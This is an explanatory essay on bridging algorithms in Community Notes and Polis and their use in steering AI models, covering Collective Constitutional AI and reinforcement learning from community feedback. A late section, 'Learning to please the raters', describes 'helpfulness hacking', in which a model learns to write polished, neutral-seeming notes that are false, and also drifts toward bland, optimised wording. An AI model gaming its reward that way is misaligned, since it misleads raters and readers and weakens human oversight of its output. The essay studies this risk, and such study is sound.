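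These low rates are also less damaging for a deliberation than for fact-checking. Community Notes has to decide whether to display each note, while a deliberation can report divisive statements along with popular ones. People also have more room to find acceptable wording on a policy question, such as the one about Uber in Taiwan, than in a dispute over whether a claim is true.

Delay is another problem, and it matters more for notes than for consultations, which can stay open for weeks without losing their value. According to earlier research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues, posts receive about 50% fewer reposts when a note arrives within 12 hours, but under 10% fewer when it arrives after about 48 hours. In July, Campbell (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* that X planned to message users about posts that receive a note, which could help reach people who had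 already scrolled past.

A shortage of raters would be more serious. Megill and colleagues suggested starting with topics in a single municipality, where relatively few people would vote. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide, and that 7.8% of the Greek notes were published. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, about the same as the global rate. A small city might likewise seem to lack common ground because too few residents had voted.

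The data also bear on Ovadya's hope that new rewards would change what people write. Community Notes has rewarded broad appeal since 2022, yet 71% of the notes in the 2026 data still fell on their author's side of the main political divide, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Without a comparable figure from before the bridging algorithm, the data can't show whether the reward had any effect, but it clearly hasn't been enough to make most authors write notes near the middle of that divide.

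### One line of disagreement or two

The Birdwatch team used a single viewpoint factor because a second one had hardly improved the model's predictions. With far more ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second factor helped. They gave each rater and each note a second viewpoint factor, added the product of these new factors to the Birdwatch formula, and tested the model on ratings they had held back. The typical error was 0.377 with no viewpoint factor, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second factor no longer helped when they shuffled the ratings at random, so the improvement reflects a real pattern in how people vote.

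They interpret the main line as left against right and the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets. Two conservatives might hold the same position on the main line but disagree completely about vaccine regulators. If both find a note helpful, their agreement crosses a real divide, but the single-factor model counts it only as agreement between two people with similar views.

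To check that the second line was not just a by-product of particular topics, Andreou and Sirivianos placed raters using eight topics and then predicted their votes on two others, COVID and Ukraine. The second line improved these predictions more than the first did. But it correlated only weakly (0.26) with the supposed trust line, so the evidence that a second line exists is much stronger than the evidence that it represents trust.

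The missing second factor seems to matter most for notes that divide raters little by politics but sharply over trust. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth that divided raters least by politics. X published 71.5% of those that also divided raters least on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second factor would not by itself get these notes published, because their intercepts remain low in the two-factor model. X would also have to decide whether to require support across both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is looser.

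This choice would be harder in Megill's system, which is meant to handle any subject. Polis draws a new map for each conversation, so the map for an argument about taxis can show the divisions particular to that argument. A scale learned from all of Twitter would start with much more information about each voter, but it might miss a purely local split, such as one between homeowners and tenants. The proposal to apply "the existing Birdwatch algorithm" does not specify whether Twitter would fit it to each conversation or to the whole site.

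### The pressure to agree

In September 2022 Twitter introduced Rating Impact, a score for Community Notes contributors that rises when their ratings match a note's final status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes, and they can lose that right if three of their last five notes end up rated not helpful.

Alimohammadi and colleagues suspected that this would teach people to vote for the expected winner. In their model, a contributor's rating is

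rating = ρ × own judgement + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to their own opinion. Someone who privately rates a note 0.2 but expects it to succeed with 0.9 would report 0.41 if ρ is 0.7, and 0.62 if ρ is 0.4. The model assumes that ρ falls as a subject becomes more controversial, so the ratings would become least honest where disagreement is most informative.

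They then reran the published algorithm on ratings from before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between ratings and viewpoint match fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

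The pattern fits the theory, but the cause is hard to isolate because in the same weeks Twitter opened the notes to all US users, relaxed its definition of "helpful" and changed owners. Alimohammadi and colleagues partly address this by comparing early users with those who joined after the change, and they found that the early users' viewpoint factors shifted more. An influx of new raters is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, but the comparison cannot rule out the other changes.

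They propose weighting each rater by how predictable that person's ratings are, given their viewpoint, rather than by how often they agree with the result. A consistent dissenter would then keep full influence. In tests on later data, this weighting reduced the median prediction error by 28% and the mean error by 6%.

Neither Megill's plan nor Polis rewards people for agreeing with the outcome. But the Birdwatch algorithm that Megill and colleagues wanted to reuse already dropped raters who had too often disagreed with its provisional verdicts. In a deliberation, where people are supposed to disagree, that filter would remove some of the opinions the map is meant to record.

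## From ranking posts to steering AI models, 2023 to 2026

Megill's published remarks on AI are mostly about how language models could help run a deliberation. In "Coherent Mode", besides tracking local topics, the models would group statements by theme and help choose which ones went into the final report. Megill and colleagues thought this was perhaps the greatest risk in their plan. They called language models "inherently risky" because people often cannot predict or explain the models' errors, and because the models absorb biases from their training text. They wanted to limit the models to tasks where people could review the output.

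Megill returned to the subject in June 2023 as the last author of a paper written with researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem that each successful Polis conversation took dozens of hours of human analysis. It lists the jobs a language model might take over, from the most feasible and least risky to the most speculative: sorting comments into topics, writing summaries, moderating, choosing which statements people see, identifying consensus, and predicting how someone would vote on a statement they haven't seen.

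Small and colleagues tried Claude mainly on comments from a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, which about 2,000 of the city's 65,000 residents had joined. Claude sorted the comments into topics and subtopics without being asked for two levels, and the result matched what the researchers expected from their own analysis. The check was informal, since they judged the topics themselves and did not rigorously test whether repeated runs gave the same ones. Their main safeguard was Polis's existing voting, because participants can also vote on statements and summaries that a model drafts. They regard this human feedback as vital.

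### OpenAI asks for advice

OpenAI was interested in using deliberation to decide how its chatbots should behave. Perrigo's TIME article *Inside OpenAI’s Plan to Make AI More ‘Democratic’* (2024) opens with Megill meeting co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and six other staff members at the company's San Francisco office in early May 2023. Zaremba wanted Megill's help. Megill objected to elections because voters have to squeeze many beliefs into one vote every few years. Perrigo reports that Megill was advising OpenAI on technology that could help the public agree on rules for AI.

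Zaremba and his colleague Arka Dhar also questioned Audrey Tang about Polis that year. In *Conversation with OpenAI*, a transcript from Taiwan's digital ministry (moda), Dhar said that almost everyone agrees with a generic statement such as "sky is blue", but people disagree about details. Tang answered that general statements help early on by showing that agreement is possible, and that participants propose more detailed ones if the conversation runs for three or four weeks. A company that needs rules for particular cases would have to wait until then.

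Tang also told OpenAI that the Polis algorithm is essentially "clone proof", because 10,000 people who vote identically collapse into one point on the map and cannot make a minority group disappear. That claim is too strong, because although group-informed consensus ignores group size, 10,000 identical voters would still shift the averages and directions Polis uses to draw the map. They would also dominate the agreement rate of whichever group they landed in. Anyone who wanted to influence a chatbot's rules would have a reason to organize such votes.

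On 25 May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), lists Polis and Twitter's Community Notes among its inspirations and names Megill and Ovadya in its acknowledgements. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, at least at first.

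The teams presented their work at OpenAI's demonstration day later in the year. One had used Polis with an international group and in Taiwan. The international participants largely agreed that a mix of stakeholders should take part in discussions of global AI regulation, but they disagreed about pursuing superintelligence. In Taiwan, people disagreed about whether ChatGPT should write jokes about LGBTQ groups. Another team found fairly even support for its draft policy across segments of the US population, but admitted that it might simply have chosen an uncontroversial subject.

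Megill is not publicly known to have proposed using bridging to train AI models. The publicity for his 2025 interview on The Futurists podcast, *Colin Megill on Computational Democracy*, is about Polis and partisan division. The proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project, X and several universities, and Tang has promoted the idea in talks.

### A constitution from Polis votes

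Companies train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, fitting a reward model that predicts those preferences, and adjusting the chatbot until its answers score highly on that model. If the reward model learns a single average preference, an answer that most raters love and a minority detests can score as high as one that everybody finds acceptable.

Bridging can enter this process before training, when a public agrees on written principles, or during training, if the reward depends on approval from people with different viewpoints. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, tried written principles in 2023. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write that, to their knowledge, the result was the first language model fine-tuned with input collected from the public.

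The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people who had no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis that made them cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, along with demands that changing the AI's written principles could not meet, such as having it report illegal activity.

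Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by group-informed consensus, broke them into separate ideas, and worked down the list until they had 95. They chose that number to match the constitution Anthropic was using for Claude, so that the two documents would be comparable. The effective cut-off was a consensus score of 0.723.

With two groups, a statement reaches the cut-off of 0.723 if about 85% of each group agrees with it, since 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. If one group agrees unanimously, the other has to reach about 72%. The median statement scored 0.70, so the cut-off was just above the middle of the list. Participants agreed about most of what they read, and ranking by overall agreement might have produced much the same constitution.

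The votes were also sparse, and the average participant voted on fewer than 40 of the 275 statements. Blair and colleagues' results with missing votes are therefore some reason to distrust the ranking. Errors would matter most for statements near the cut-off, and there were probably many of those, because the median was so close to it.

Huang and colleagues merged similar statements by hand so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. For both they used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model judges answers against written principles and training rewards the answers that fit better. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as age and gender, and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.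 When users raised contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer.

The experiment is good evidence that a company can turn public votes into training material without making the model less capable, but much weaker evidence for bridging. The constitutions differed in content and wording, and Huang and colleagues did not train a third model on statements chosen by simple majority. They also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

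CIP called the work "necessarily imperfect" and hoped that developers would build such processes into their main models. OpenAI moved in that direction after its grants, and by April 2024 it had formed a "Collective Alignment" team to design a process for collecting public input and using it to train its models. OpenAI (2026) put "democratization" first among five principles in its June policy agenda. These are commitments, though, and the company still decides which questions the public gets to answer.

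*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects more broadly that projects looking for optimal points of agreement tend to ignore that politics involves organised factions competing for power. In the Anthropic experiment, the researchers set the question, moderated the statements and picked the cut-off, and participants could not make the company adopt the result. Better scoring would still leave the researchers and the company in control. A constitution built from points of agreement also gives a model little guidance on the subjects that divide people most, because statements about them are the ones that fail the cut-off.

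### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

The other approach derives the reward from Community Notes ratings. Li, De and colleagues, including Coleman and Baxter from the Birdwatch team, propose in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) that language models should write notes alongside human contributors, while only humans rate them. They call their training method reinforcement learning from community feedback.

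Developers first train a reward model on the public record of notes and ratings to predict how various types of raters would rate a new note. The language model drafts a note, the reward model simulates ratings for it, and the bridging formula turns these into an expected note intercept, the part of a note's helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain. This expected intercept is the reward, and training makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring notes. When the model writes notes for real posts, human raters judge them, and their ratings become new training data.

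An invented example shows how the choice of reward matters. Suppose 80% of raters are on side A and 20% on side B, and the reward model makes these predictions for two drafts. The intercepts use the simplified Birdwatch setting, with a global average of 0.5 and no penalties.

| Draft | Side A finds it helpful | Side B finds it helpful | Average over all raters | Expected intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
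| First | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Second | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.23 |

A reward based on the average would push the language model towards the first draft, which most of side B rejects. The intercept is much higher for the second draft. The reward model predicts ratings before the formula combines them, so developers could also change the formula later, for instance to require agreement across the second line of disagreement that Andreou and Sirivianos found.

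Li and colleagues present the method as a direction for research and report no model trained with it. Audrey Tang has described it as already in use, saying in a transcript on archive.tw that X does reinforcement learning from community feedback. Elsewhere, Tang calls the approach "horizontal alignment", in which an AI earns a reward when polarised camps understand each other more. X has opened an interface through which outside developers can submit AI-written notes and receive human ratings. Those ratings could be used for training, but collecting them does not mean that X trains on them. The proposed reward would also measure whether people find a note helpful, rather than whether they understand each other.

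*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses "reinforcement learning from community feedback" in a different sense, to mean training a model on preferences inferred from scientific citations. This version does not necessarily involve bridging, because a much-cited paper may appeal to only one camp.

### AI note writers on X

AI models already write Community Notes on X. Developers can connect Grok, Gemini or GPT to the system and have the model draft notes, according to Tang. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, reported in June 2026 that AI-written notes took 304 ratings for each successful correction, compared with 908 for notes written by people.

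Raters' time is scarce, so a threefold difference matters. Li and colleagues worried that models would produce more notes than volunteers could rate, but the R Street figures suggest that AI notes have so far needed fewer ratings per success. The figures don't show that AI writes better notes, because a writer that concentrates on easy subjects such as scams will also need fewer ratings per success. A fair test would compare AI and human notes on the same posts. If AI writers submit enough drafts, raters' total workload can grow even as each success takes fewer ratings.

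Li and colleagues suggest ways to reduce that burden. Software could group nearly identical drafts and show raters only a few different ones, or reuse a note people have already approved when the same claim appears in another post. Reuse would save the most work, but they warn that attaching notes to posts where people see no need for them could damage trust.

They also worry that if AI writes good notes quickly and in large numbers, human contributors may lose interest and some may stop rating as well. The models would then lose people's first-hand knowledge of breaking news and niche subjects, along with some of the ratings that were supposed to keep the system under human control.

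### Learning to please the raters

A model trained on helpfulness ratings learns whatever raters reward, and accuracy is only part of that. Li and colleagues use the term "helpfulness hacking" for the danger that a model may become very good at writing polished, apparently neutral notes that are false. More capable models could make this worse because they can assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim. Bridging filters out notes that appeal to only one side, but it doesn't filter out falsehoods that both sides find plausible.

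Their answer is to give raters AI assistance. One model would attack a note, checking whether its sources support it and searching for contrary evidence, another would defend it, and the human rater would judge. This would probably catch invented sources and misquotations. It is less reassuring when the evidence is hard to interpret, because the rater could be won over by the more persuasive debater instead of the more persuasive note. Li and colleagues accept that the assistants can also make mistakes.

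Blandness is another likely result. Li and colleagues expect that a model trained only to maximise the predicted intercept would quickly settle on a safe, "optimally inoffensive" style. Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous Polis statements did not score higher on bridging, which is somewhat reassuring, but people wrote those statements without thousands of rounds of practice against a scoring formula. Training optimises much harder for the score and could produce empty wording that human authors never tried. Li and colleagues propose an extra reward for notes that are new in style, framing or research. It is unclear how large this reward should be, because rewarding novelty could also encourage notes that are merely odd.

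A reward model would copy the flaws in the ratings. If contributors vote for the expected winner, as Alimohammadi and colleagues suspect, the model's predictions would partly reflect conformity rather than honest opinion. Its simulated dissenters would be milder than the real ones, and notes would seem to bridge divides better than they do.

### Simulated voters

Small and colleagues put vote prediction last on their 2023 list of uses for Polis, as the most speculative and the riskiest. They would use predictions only to amplify what participants have said. They rejected replacing participants with simulations on both ethical and performance grounds, and warned that substituting models built by one population for whole groups of another would be "catastrophic" for large-scale deliberation. They thought even accurate simulations could cause people to lose faith in the process.

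Accurately predicting the votes missing from a typical Polis conversation could make its scores more stable. Remesh already uses the similarity of statements to infer opinions where it has no votes. But a model's errors are unlikely to be random. If it predicts a small group's views badly, the group may seem to accept a statement it would have rejected, and group-informed consensus no longer protects minorities, which was its main purpose.

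AI mediation can use predictions and still leave the final judgment to people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes the Habermas Machine, which writes many possible statements of a group's common ground, predicts how each participant would rank them, and picks a winner through a simulated election. The participants then rated the winning statements and endorsed them more than statements by human mediators. The simulation narrowed the choice, and the participants' ratings would have revealed a bad prediction.

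Reinforcement learning from community feedback has the same safeguard when it is used to write notes, because human raters still decide whether X shows them. But Li and colleagues also describe Community Notes as a possible foundation for aligning AI with a plurality of views. A general chatbot trained on the same reward would answer millions of people in private. No human would rate an answer before the user read it, so the only raters involved would be the simulated ones.
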